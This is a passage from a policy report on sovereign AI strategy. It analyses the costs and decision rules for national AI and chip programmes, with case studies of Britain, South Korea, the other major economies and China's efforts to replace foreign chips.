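Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can afford to run capable models at home but cannot train at the frontier. A newcomer would need billions of dollars, with spending multiplying every year, as well as gigawatts of power and researchers it does not have and could not hire. They argue that trying would divert money from better protection, and that for a poor state a pound spent on basic cyber security "almost certainly" does more than a pound spent on training models. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) similarly concludes that countries do best by choosing what to build layer by layer, but it gives no costs to support this.

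The first half of the conclusion holds for middle-income and rich states but is less secure for poor ones. CNAS finds that outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed investment in sovereign AI rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, so a full set of domestic machines could take much of the budget. The University of Cape Town is building shared computing for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, which would rent enough B200s to run one copy of Kimi K3 for 13 months. States in this position would have to use smaller models or share machines with their neighbours.

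Satellite navigation is a serious counterexample to the second half. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves cite this history as evidence that assurances between allies are never fully credible.

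Galileo, however, had a fixed target. Once its satellites could give a ship its position, the system stayed useful for years, even as GPS improved. A frontier model falls behind newer ones within months. The comparison with Galileo would favour building if AI progress levelled off, because a state could then catch up once and stay level, but forecasts of a plateau have so far come too early.

Cyber defence is a better argument for having frontier models. If attackers use the strongest models and defenders have only last year's, the defenders may miss flaws that the attackers find. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, calling a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They propose negotiating for access, which is cheaper than building but depends on a foreign decision.

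The decision rule shows roughly when building would be worth the money. Suppose a frontier programme costs $2 billion a year and would prevent 95% of the loss from a cut-off, compared with 70% for a fallback. With a 10% chance of a year-long cut-off, the extra protection is worth $2 billion only if a cut-off would cost at least about $220 million a day. That is about 2% of the daily output of a $4 trillion economy. Few countries are that large or that dependent on AI yet, but a group of them could be. However, the programme's cost would keep multiplying, and the group's members would still need foreign chips.

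The case for training a smaller model is much stronger, because the open-weight fallback depends on other people's releases, which may stop. Suppose there is a 20% chance that releases have stopped by the time a year-long cut-off comes. Suppose also that the ageing fallback would then avoid only 40% of the loss instead of 70%. With the original 10% annual chance of a cut-off and loss of $20 million a day, the ability to train a replacement is worth about $44 million a year. That would probably justify the cost of a programme on South Korea's scale. If the government expects only 19-day cut-offs, the same ability is worth about $2 million a year, and the government should adapt somebody else's model.

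## Choosing and running a core technology programme

Once a government knows roughly what its options cost, it has to choose which technologies to fund. It can end the dependence that would do the most harm if the supplier withdrew, or it can build something that other countries will need.

### Two rules for choosing what to fund

The two rules correspond to Japan's aims of autonomy, which reduces the loss from a cut-off, and indispensability, which makes a cut-off less likely. To compare them, suppose one foreign government would cut off several layers of a country's AI stack together. If p is the yearly chance of that, L the total loss and Lᵢ the part that comes from one layer, closing the gap in that layer saves at most p × Lᵢ a year. Becoming indispensable lowers the chance by Δp and saves Δp × L. The second rule is better when

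Δp / p > Lᵢ / L.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the loss from a cut-off (L) is $100 billion, including $20 billion from losing access to models, and that the annual chance of a cut-off (p) is 10%. Replacing foreign models completely with domestic ones would reduce the expected loss by $2 billion a year. An export that foreigners need would achieve the same reduction if it lowered the chance of a cut-off to 8%. The domestic models might save less, because a service that runs on them still needs chips and cloud computing.

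| Technology | Close the most dangerous gap | Build what others need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The gap takes longest to close and a factory costs over $20 billion, so most states can only keep spares and buy from several designers | Fund a component that foreign chipmakers will buy, such as optical links between chips |
| Models | Keep an open-weight fallback running at home | Train models for neglected languages or sciences, since other developers give general ones away |
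| Energy | Build power stations and grid connections if they limit inference capacity at home | Sell computing to foreign customers, who can usually buy it elsewhere |
| Evaluation tools | Fund these early, because the state cannot judge a foreign model without them | Offer trusted tests to other governments, which brings influence but little power to deny |

A small state has good reason to prefer the second rule. Its home market cannot support a full set of AI industries, but a company that makes one excellent component can sell it worldwide. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, has the only maker of EUV machines. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the strategy of a British state venture fund, follows this reasoning. It favours a "sovereign edge" in fields where Britain could lead, such as efficient computing and AI for science, and rejects a "sovereign wall"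 around the whole AI industry.

The Dutch example also shows a weakness of the second rule. Washington pressed the Dutch government to stop an EUV sale to China, so a small state may not be free to use its leverage. Leverage also takes years to build, while a fallback works as soon as engineers install it. A small state should therefore first close the gaps that it can fix for only tens of millions of dollars, such as a missing fallback or testing team, and then apply the second rule to the rest of its budget.

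### Five ways to spend the money

Private companies spend too little on some technologies that would benefit the country as a whole. Economists call this a market failure, and each funding instrument suits a different kind of failure.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that companies underinvest in research because others can use the results without paying for them. Government grants can fund this research, but the main danger is paying for work that companies would have done anyway. If 60% of a £100 million programme goes to such work, the government gets £40 million of extra research, and each extra pound of research costs it £2.50.

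A contest between developers is useful when officials can't tell which one is best, because it makes them show what they can do. But it also divides scarce chips among them, rewards whatever the judges decide to measure, and can damage the reputation of a good company that loses.

State investment funds provide money that private investors do not, because those investors are reluctant to wait a decade for a return and do not value security benefits that a company cannot sell. A fund can fail by backing companies that investors had good reason to avoid, or by joining a funding round that private investors would have filled without it.

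Public computing helps users who need a thousand accelerators for a month and none the month after. Few could justify buying a cluster, so the state spreads the cost over many users. The state wastes its money if the site has too few engineers to keep it running, or if the chips age while researchers wait for access.

A government can also be the first buyer. Few customers want to be the first to rely on an untested chip, although they would all learn from the first one's experience. In an advance market commitment, a government promises, before a product is ready, to buy it if it meets a specification. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines. A company can show such a promise to investors, and in the purest form taxpayers pay only on delivery. But officials may relax the specification for a national favourite, or the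 company may never find a second customer.

### Britain's AI Hardware Plan

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, combines grants, investment, public computing and early purchases. It relies on a forecast that demand will move from general-purpose GPUs towards chips designed for particular jobs, especially inference. A few companies dominate the chip market now, but this shift would give new designers a chance. Britain has several promising ones, as well as the chip designer Arm and research strength in photonics, which uses light to move or process data.

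The plan also assumes that the profits from British inventions too often go abroad. Sovereign AI names DeepMind and Arm as British successes, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm.

The government values the plan at over £1.1 billion. Its main items add up as follows:

| Item | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, the public computing network for researchers | £750 million | 67% |
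| Venture fund for hardware companies | Up to £150 million | 13% |
| Prototypes, research grants and a test laboratory | £120 million | 11% |
| Skills | £80 million | 7% |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million | 2% |
| Total | £1,118 million | 100% |

The plan describes the total as "public and private investment", but the public money in these items is enough to reach it. The venture fund's money comes from the state-owned British Business Bank, and an American firm, Playground Global, will manage the fund. The skills money is small compared with the shortage of workers. The government expects the industry to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030, but it will provide 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three academic years. Few students with relevant degrees currently enter the industry.

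Two-thirds of the money is for one machine, which will combine several kinds of chip and may eventually include quantum computers. The government has reserved £400 million of the £750 million for specialised chips. An advance market commitment of £150 million pays for new inference chips, and a second purchase of £250 million will follow.

The machine has to serve researchers and support chip start-ups, and these purposes may conflict. Researchers usually want familiar chips that run their existing software, while a start-up needs somebody to try its new ones. If scientists avoid the new chips, the government will have supported an industry but failed the laboratories that the machine is for.

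British-designed chips would also give less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests. The government concedes that only a few places can make the most advanced chips, and it plans to arrange access to factories abroad. A British design would give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but a halt in Taiwanese production could still cut off supply.

### What Britain has bought so far

The government had promised to award the £150 million commitment in the summer, but did so on 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announces contracts worth £146.8 million for three start-ups, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and predicts 450 jobs.

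Fractile had little trouble raising money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), it raised more than £500 million in November at a valuation of over £5 billion. The whole December order, even if it had all gone to Fractile, would have been worth less than a third of that round. The order is easier to justify than the state's investment, because a company with plenty of capital may still lack a customer. But investors may have paid more in November because they expected the order.

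On 8 December the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) presented the plan as well under way. "Delivered" overstates the progress, because the list includes contracts announced two days earlier and £35 million in research funding calls. The amount paid out is probably much lower. The concrete results so far are bursaries for 700 students and a test laboratory that runs real AI workloads on British hardware. It is too early to know whether any of the three companies can compete with Nvidia.

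The Sovereign AI fund has a separate £500 million and makes early-stage investments of up to £10 million, so it could support at least 50 companies. It also offers start-ups up to a million GPU-hours, worth about $4.6 million at September's rental price for an H200, and pays for fast visas for their researchers. Fractile was no longer early-stage when the fund invested. If the fund kept to its usual limit, it supplied at most 2% of the November round, too little to have made much difference.

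Sovereign AI also runs a £180 million scheme to buy research and development from small British companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts on 2 December. They total £5.1 million, or 3% of the scheme.

Both contracts deal with dependence more directly than the chip purchases do. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems underneath, which should help them recover faster from a cut-off. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure. The company has already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

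### South Korea's contest

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a domestic model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. It chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

In January 2026, teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated. A dispute had arisen during the first round over what counts as homegrown, because Naver's model reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then recruited the start-up Motif Technologies to fill a vacant place.

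The second round ended in August with another dispute. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry eliminated Motif although its model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark. No other model from outside the United States and China ranked as high. Detailed scores followed two days later, and 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives them for each part of the evaluation:

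| Part | Points available | Average score | Best team and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis benchmark | 25 | 9.5 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean government agency's benchmark | 15 | 13.1 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.5 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.0 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

Upstage did not come first in any part of the evaluation but advanced with SK Telecom and LG. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had outstanding technology but scored lower for usability and practical application. Motif's lead on the global benchmark could not make up for those lower scores. The gap between the best and worst teams was 5 points in the user evaluations but only 4 on the two benchmarks combined, so users' opinions could outweigh a lead in measured performance.

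The ministry had announced that it wanted to reach the frontier, but it weighted the scores largely towards producing a model people would use. The criteria make sense for that purpose but less sense for reaching the frontier, because they eliminated the team that had come closest to it.

### A larger bet on fewer companies

Within weeks of the second round, the ministry was reviewing the whole contest. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said in August that its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", and officials also argued that Anthropic's Mythos had changed the competition. On 2 October, Ryu announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 0.8 trillion won for training data.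 The GPU budget works out at about $290,000 per GPU, several times the price of a chip in earlier frontier clusters. That sum presumably covers much more than the chips.

Ryu explained the change of method in an interview by 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. He said that giving each team about 1,000 GPUs would not be enough to keep up with frontier models, and that companies and experts agreed on concentrating resources. Some of those companies could receive the money, so their agreement is not surprising. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. The new aim is a model nearly as good as China's best open ones.

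The government will buy shares instead of giving grants, partly so that the public can get part of any profits. Bae told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving the project to the contest's two winners (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). It switched to an open call and an equity investment because giving two companies ten times as many GPUs as before might look like favouritism.

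That did not satisfy Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker. He expects private investors to add 11 trillion won to the public share, and warned that a company with 16 trillion won could become a monopoly for a favoured group. Park also complained that the ministry had not provided even the document that first proposed the project. Bae replied that the ministry had handed over all official records but conceded that some planning meetings had no minutes.

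No developer had received any of the 4.7 trillion won when the plan was announced. The ministry intended to invite applications once parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose recipients around February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The contest continues, and each team receives about 1,000 B200s in the second half of 2026. Renting that many for six months at September's price would cost about $30 million.

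The two projects may end up competing for the same users. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds. Bae answers that many industries need AI designed for their own cost, speed and security requirements, which may not call for a huge model. This is a reasonable case for specialised models, but the ministry made a different case when it set the 95% target.

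### Japan, India, the European Union and the United States

International totals are a poor guide to how much governments have spent. CNAS finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment outside the United States and China, but warns that the figures combine announced plans and signed contracts with money already spent.

With its largest project, Japan is trying to close the chip gap. In November 2024 the government announced a plan to provide more than 10 trillion yen in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. By 2025 it had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Japan. Rapidus showed working prototype transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. The hard part will be achieving a high yield of working chips, which TSMC has decades of practice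 in doing.

India's government approved 104 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Spending began slowly, and officials revised the first year's budget down from 5.5 billion rupees to 1.7 billion. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) reports that by early 2026 the mission offered 38,000 GPUs, all from American companies, and that spending on chip factories and data centres had brought limited results. India has done better with models. Health and education services are using models from Sarvam, a state-supported company that aims to cover all 22 national languages. Rural patients can use them to book appointments and get medical advice through WhatsApp.

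The European Union's most ambitious plan is to build four or five "AI gigafactories", computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, and 76 groups had expressed non-binding interest by that June. The fund works out to €4 billion to €5 billion per site, which would barely cover the computing cluster. Europe's smaller public machines are further along. Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, opened in September 2025 and passed a billion billion calculations a second that November.

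The United States has put most of its chip funding into factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing, which the government pays out as companies reach agreed milestones. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants and had received $1.5 billion by early 2025. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made there, but the United States still depended on Taiwan for the chips' advanced packaging.

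The US government has also moved from giving companies grants towards taking shares in them. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already awarded but not paid. Three months later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data for AI research, but the order that created it provided no new money.

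### Signs that a programme is failing

An unused model is the clearest sign that a programme has failed, and officials can check for this before the money runs out. South Korea will soon provide a test. *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bae announced the model in July. If ministries are free to choose and still use a foreign model, the developers need to find out why. Ordering ministries to use the national model would raise usage figures but hide the problem.

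For a public computing site, the best early measure is the share of available hours that go to useful work. If running an accelerator costs c an hour and renting one costs r, owning it is cheaper only when this share is above

c / r.

If owning a B200 chip costs a government $4 an hour, counting purchase, power and staff, and renting one costs $6.75, owning is cheaper only if the chip is busy more than about 59% of the time. A site that saves money by hiring too few engineers may fall below that, because jobs crash and users give up. At 30% use, each useful hour costs over $13, about twice the rental price.

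First-buyer schemes need a different test. The British government's order will have succeeded if Fractile, OLIX and Lumai have sold chips to private customers a few years from now. If the government is still their only large customer, it will be paying to keep them in business.

Supporters of these programmes say such tests miss the main benefit, which is that people learn. An industry official quoted by Nam credits South Korea's contest with enlarging the country's pool of AI talent. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Park said the project had achieved too little for all its publicity, and Bae answered that the many start-ups taking part were forming an AI ecosystem (서 and 안, 2026, *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*).

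Motif is the best evidence for Bae's argument. It joined the contest in February and six months later had the highest-ranked model outside the United States and China. But Motif may have had most of that ability before it joined. The contest then eliminated it, and Ryu admitted that losing had stigmatised companies, which could drive away the engineers the project had helped to train.

Learning is a real return, but officials can use it to excuse almost any result if they mention it only after missing their targets. They should decide in advance how to measure it. They could count the engineers who have worked on a full training run, check how many still work in the country three years later, and compare both figures with those for similar companies that received no support. The British bursaries need similar follow-up, since the 700 students will ease the shortage only if they go on to design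 chips.

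## Replacing foreign chips under embargo: China's record

China has tried harder than any other country to replace foreign AI hardware, with more money and engineers than any middle power has. It has had little choice, because American export controls have kept the best accelerators from its companies since 2022, and the Dutch company ASML has never delivered an EUV lithography machine there. Chinese firms now sell AI chips by the million, but the factories that make the advanced ones still depend on other Dutch machines.

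### The whole-nation system

Chinese officials call their method the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). Under the old one, the government concentrated scientists, factories and money on a few goals, and China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970. Those projects had one customer, who cared little about cost. A chipmaker has to produce millions of working chips at a price that companies will pay, so the new version gives companies and markets a larger part. It works roughly like this:

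1. The Party leadership chooses the technologies, and since 2023 a Central Science and Technology Commission has coordinated the work.
2. Ministries divide each goal into tasks. They may publish a problem and let any team bid to solve it, or fund several teams at once and drop the slower ones.
3. State funds, local governments and banks supply the money.
4. Officials find the first users, through government purchases or by requiring companies to buy Chinese products.

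The lithography programme follows this pattern. Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters, identifies its main company as Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). The company took in teams from two older lithography firms. It also has a captive market because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), chipmakers adding new factory capacity have had to use at least 50% domestic equipment since the end of 2025.

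The method can waste a lot of money. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker with local government backing and a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, collapsed in 2020 without producing a commercial chip. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies still described the country's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for consolidation.

### What the 15th Five-Year Plan adds

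China's legislature approved the plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software, machine tools and three other fields. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates the phrase as "extraordinary measures". The plan does not define the phrase, but the same passage mentions prizes, subsidies that the state pays after a project succeeds, and a special system for assigning talented people to major tasks.

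On AI, the plan calls for high-performance chips, the basic software to run them, and studies of "ultra-large" computing clusters. In a second DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

The chapter on core technologies gives no budget, but national research spending gives an idea of the scale. *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, puts total research and development spending in 2025 at 3.93 trillion yuan ($584.5 billion), of which companies accounted for 77.4%. The plan aims for growth of more than 7% a year after inflation, which would bring the total to at least 5.5 trillion yuan in 2030 at 2025 prices.

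The central government's own science budget is much smaller. It rose 10% in 2026 to 426.4 billion yuan, 刘 (2026) reports in *加紧培育壮大新动能 中央本级科技支出预算增长10%*. For chips, China's third national semiconductor fund has $47.5 billion, which the government is redirecting towards lithography and chip design software. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies. These sums may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total funding.

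More money may not speed up China's progress in advanced chipmaking much. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that this is now an engineering problem, which the state can do little more to accelerate. She reads the plan as an attempt to get more out of the chips China already has, partly by moving organisations from their own scattered servers to public clouds. By her figures, China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

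### Lithography

Chinese factories make their advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology than EUV. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to print finer patterns. A factory can print even finer patterns by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds errors.

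Aishengna planned to make about five immersion lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. By 30 July Aishengna had delivered the first five for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Nobody has published figures for their speed or accuracy. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype from one of the teams that Aishengna absorbed with a machine ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries limited production to five.

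*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, uses two methods to estimate when China will catch up. One measures how long the foreign industry took to mature and adds that to the date when China began. The other finds the old ASML machine that best matches China's current one and counts the years ASML needed to get from there to the target. The forecast then takes the midpoint of the range. For a commercially viable immersion machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) gives the result as 2032 to 2038, with a median of 2035. The approach assumes China will move at about ASML's pace. China could move faster, because its engineers know which designs worked, or slower, because the best suppliers can't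 sell to it.

China is further behind in EUV lithography. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light but, as of August 2026, had not exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers are reportedly working on the programme, with Huawei coordinating. Beijing wants chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years.

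Figures for the light source support the doubters. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source the start-up Langdao Silex showed in October produces 15 watts. All else being equal, exposing a wafer with it would take 40 times as long as with ASML's. ASML's chief executive also calls Chinese rivals' progress "not significant" in Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), but he has an interest in reassuring investors.

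Langdao Silex says that 90% of its components are Chinese. *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports a similar claim by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older lithography company, about its front-end machines. Such percentages are a poor measure of independence, because the foreign 10% may include the laser or the lens.

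National averages can also hide dependence on foreign suppliers for an essential tool. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% in tools for etching and depositing material but was only 18% in lithography, mostly in less advanced machines. A factory with Chinese tools for every other step still cannot make a chip without lithography.

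### Manufacturing and memory

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's immersion machines. According to one comparison, its process needs about 19 masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) for a stage where TSMC's EUV process needs about ten. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, around double TSMC's.

Defects matter most on large chips, which is a problem for AI. If they fall at random, the share of chips without any is

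Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the piece of silicon, or die, in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the two main dies of its accelerator from about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the new Ascend 950. At SMIC's defect density, that would raise the share of perfect dies from 39% to 57%. At half that density, even the larger die would reach 63%. Huawei can sell some imperfect dies with the faulty parts switched off, so its real losses are probably smaller.

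Huawei's earlier chip, the 910C, relied on foreign components. Many of its dies reportedly came from TSMC, which had sold them to an intermediary. The analysis firm TechInsights took samples apart in 2025 and found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled the dies and memory, so sales of the 910C overstate what Chinese factories could make.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips beside the processor, may now limit output more than the processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory company CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910C processors. CXMT has plenty of capacity for ordinary memory, which Tom's Hardware expects to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's level. Stacking the chips and connecting them with few failures is harder.

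Even if China built its own lithography machine, it would still need several imports. In 2022, Japan's Tokyo Electron held 89% of the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist and develop the pattern. Chinese firms hold less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion lithography machines need. A bill in the US Congress would also stop foreign companies from servicing immersion machines already in China, which would threaten production of the chips SMIC makes today.

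### Accelerators and their software

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. In September 2026 Huawei's then chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that Huawei found data on Nvidia's share hard to collect. Market share is also poor evidence of quality when the state discourages people from buying the rival product. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August but that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

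By published specifications, Huawei's latest chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory than in computing speed. Huawei planned to release the Ascend 950DT in the last quarter of 2026 with 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, from 2024, has 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second. But according to Huawei's 2025 specifications, the new chip would be about half as fast as the H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia has released much faster products since the H200.

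Memory bandwidth sets a limit on how fast a chip can answer a single request, because it must read the model's active parameters for every token. If a model uses 33 billion parameters per token and stores each in one byte, the upper limits are

4,000 ÷ 33 ≈ 121 tokens a second for the 950DT, and
4,800 ÷ 33 ≈ 145 for the H200.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese data centre chips trail by five to ten years. That looks too pessimistic for this kind of work, though it may be fair for manufacturing.

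Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis estimates that its CloudMatrix system of 384 Ascend 910C chips performs about 1.7 times as many calculations a second as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses nearly four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. The extra electricity is less of a problem for China than for most countries because it has plenty of power, but its supply of chips is more limited.

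Weaker software is harder to make up for by adding hardware. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, has far fewer experienced users, so developers often have to rewrite the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Huawei aims for its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is quoted on the forum SemiWiki as naming production capacity and the software ecosystem as the main bottlenecks.

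### Beijing's own barriers to Nvidia

By 2026 the Chinese government was also keeping Nvidia's chips out. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Officials then discouraged companies from ordering it. In September they told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip, and in November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding could no longer install foreign AI chips.

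Washington allowed sales of the stronger H200 to China in December 2025, but this changed little. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* cites Reuters reports that Beijing approved purchases of 400,000 chips but told companies to buy only when necessary. A source said the terms were too restrictive for companies to turn approvals into orders. Chinese customs blocked shipments early in 2026, and Nvidia stopped making the H200 for China by March, according to The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*. In May, the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they placed no orders. In July, an American official told Congress that shipments had been "very few", according to AlgeriaTech, which cites CNBC.

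Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing wanted to keep investment in its own industry. Arcesati describes a more flexible "mix-and-match" policy, in which China allows foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei catches up. The approvals fit her account, but the lack of deliveries fits Lutnick's better.

The better argument for refusing imported chips is that it pushes developers onto Huawei's software. Developers who can get Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA, and Huawei needs them to find and fix the faults in CANN. The usual argument is that each imported chip takes a customer from a domestic producer. That argument is weak when the domestic producer has sold out, because refusing an H200 then leaves the buyer with no chip at all.

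### Which models use Chinese chips

Running a model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one on them. If a chip fails while serving requests, only a few users notice. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results many times a minute for weeks, so a single fault can stop them all. Developers rarely disclose all their hardware, and the best-documented cases are from 2025 and early 2026.

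| Model | Chips used for training | What the developer or press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | About 6,000 Ascend | Training used 30% of the chips' rated speed |
| iFlytek's Spark X1 (2025) | Ascend | Efficiency rose from 20% of Nvidia's to nearly 80% after joint work with Huawei |
| Ant Group's Ling-Plus (March 2025) | Cheaper chips, reportedly including Chinese ones | Cost per trillion tokens fell by a fifth, to 5.08 million yuan |
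| Zhipu's GLM-Image (January 2026) | Ascend | Zhipu says it used only Chinese hardware |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | It was the base for the R1 reasoning model |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Nvidia H800 | Moonshot published the weights |

DeepSeek's experience is the clearest example of how hard it is to replace foreign chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the launch planned for May was delayed. A month after the report, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which could run on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the day of release.

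Pangu shows that a very large model can be trained on Ascend chips, but its developers work for Huawei, which makes the chips. Their training ran at 30% of the chips' rated speed, which is respectable, since SK Telecom reached about the same share of the H200's rated 16-bit speed when it trained A.X K1. Ant's saving depends on what its chips cost, and a company in a hurry might still prefer faster ones.

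### What researchers have measured

The embargo's effect on Chinese research is harder to establish than the number of chips. National research spending grew by about 11.5% a year from 2015 to 2020 and by about 10% a year from 2021 to 2025, with no sudden increase. But chip companies account for only part of that spending, so a surge in their share might not show in the total.

Academic studies have mostly addressed related questions. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents from both countries to measure how much inventors in each field build on the other country's work. In fields where the two countries had decoupled, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This would fit with China working hard to reinvent technology it used to buy, but fields can decouple for many reasons besides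 export controls.

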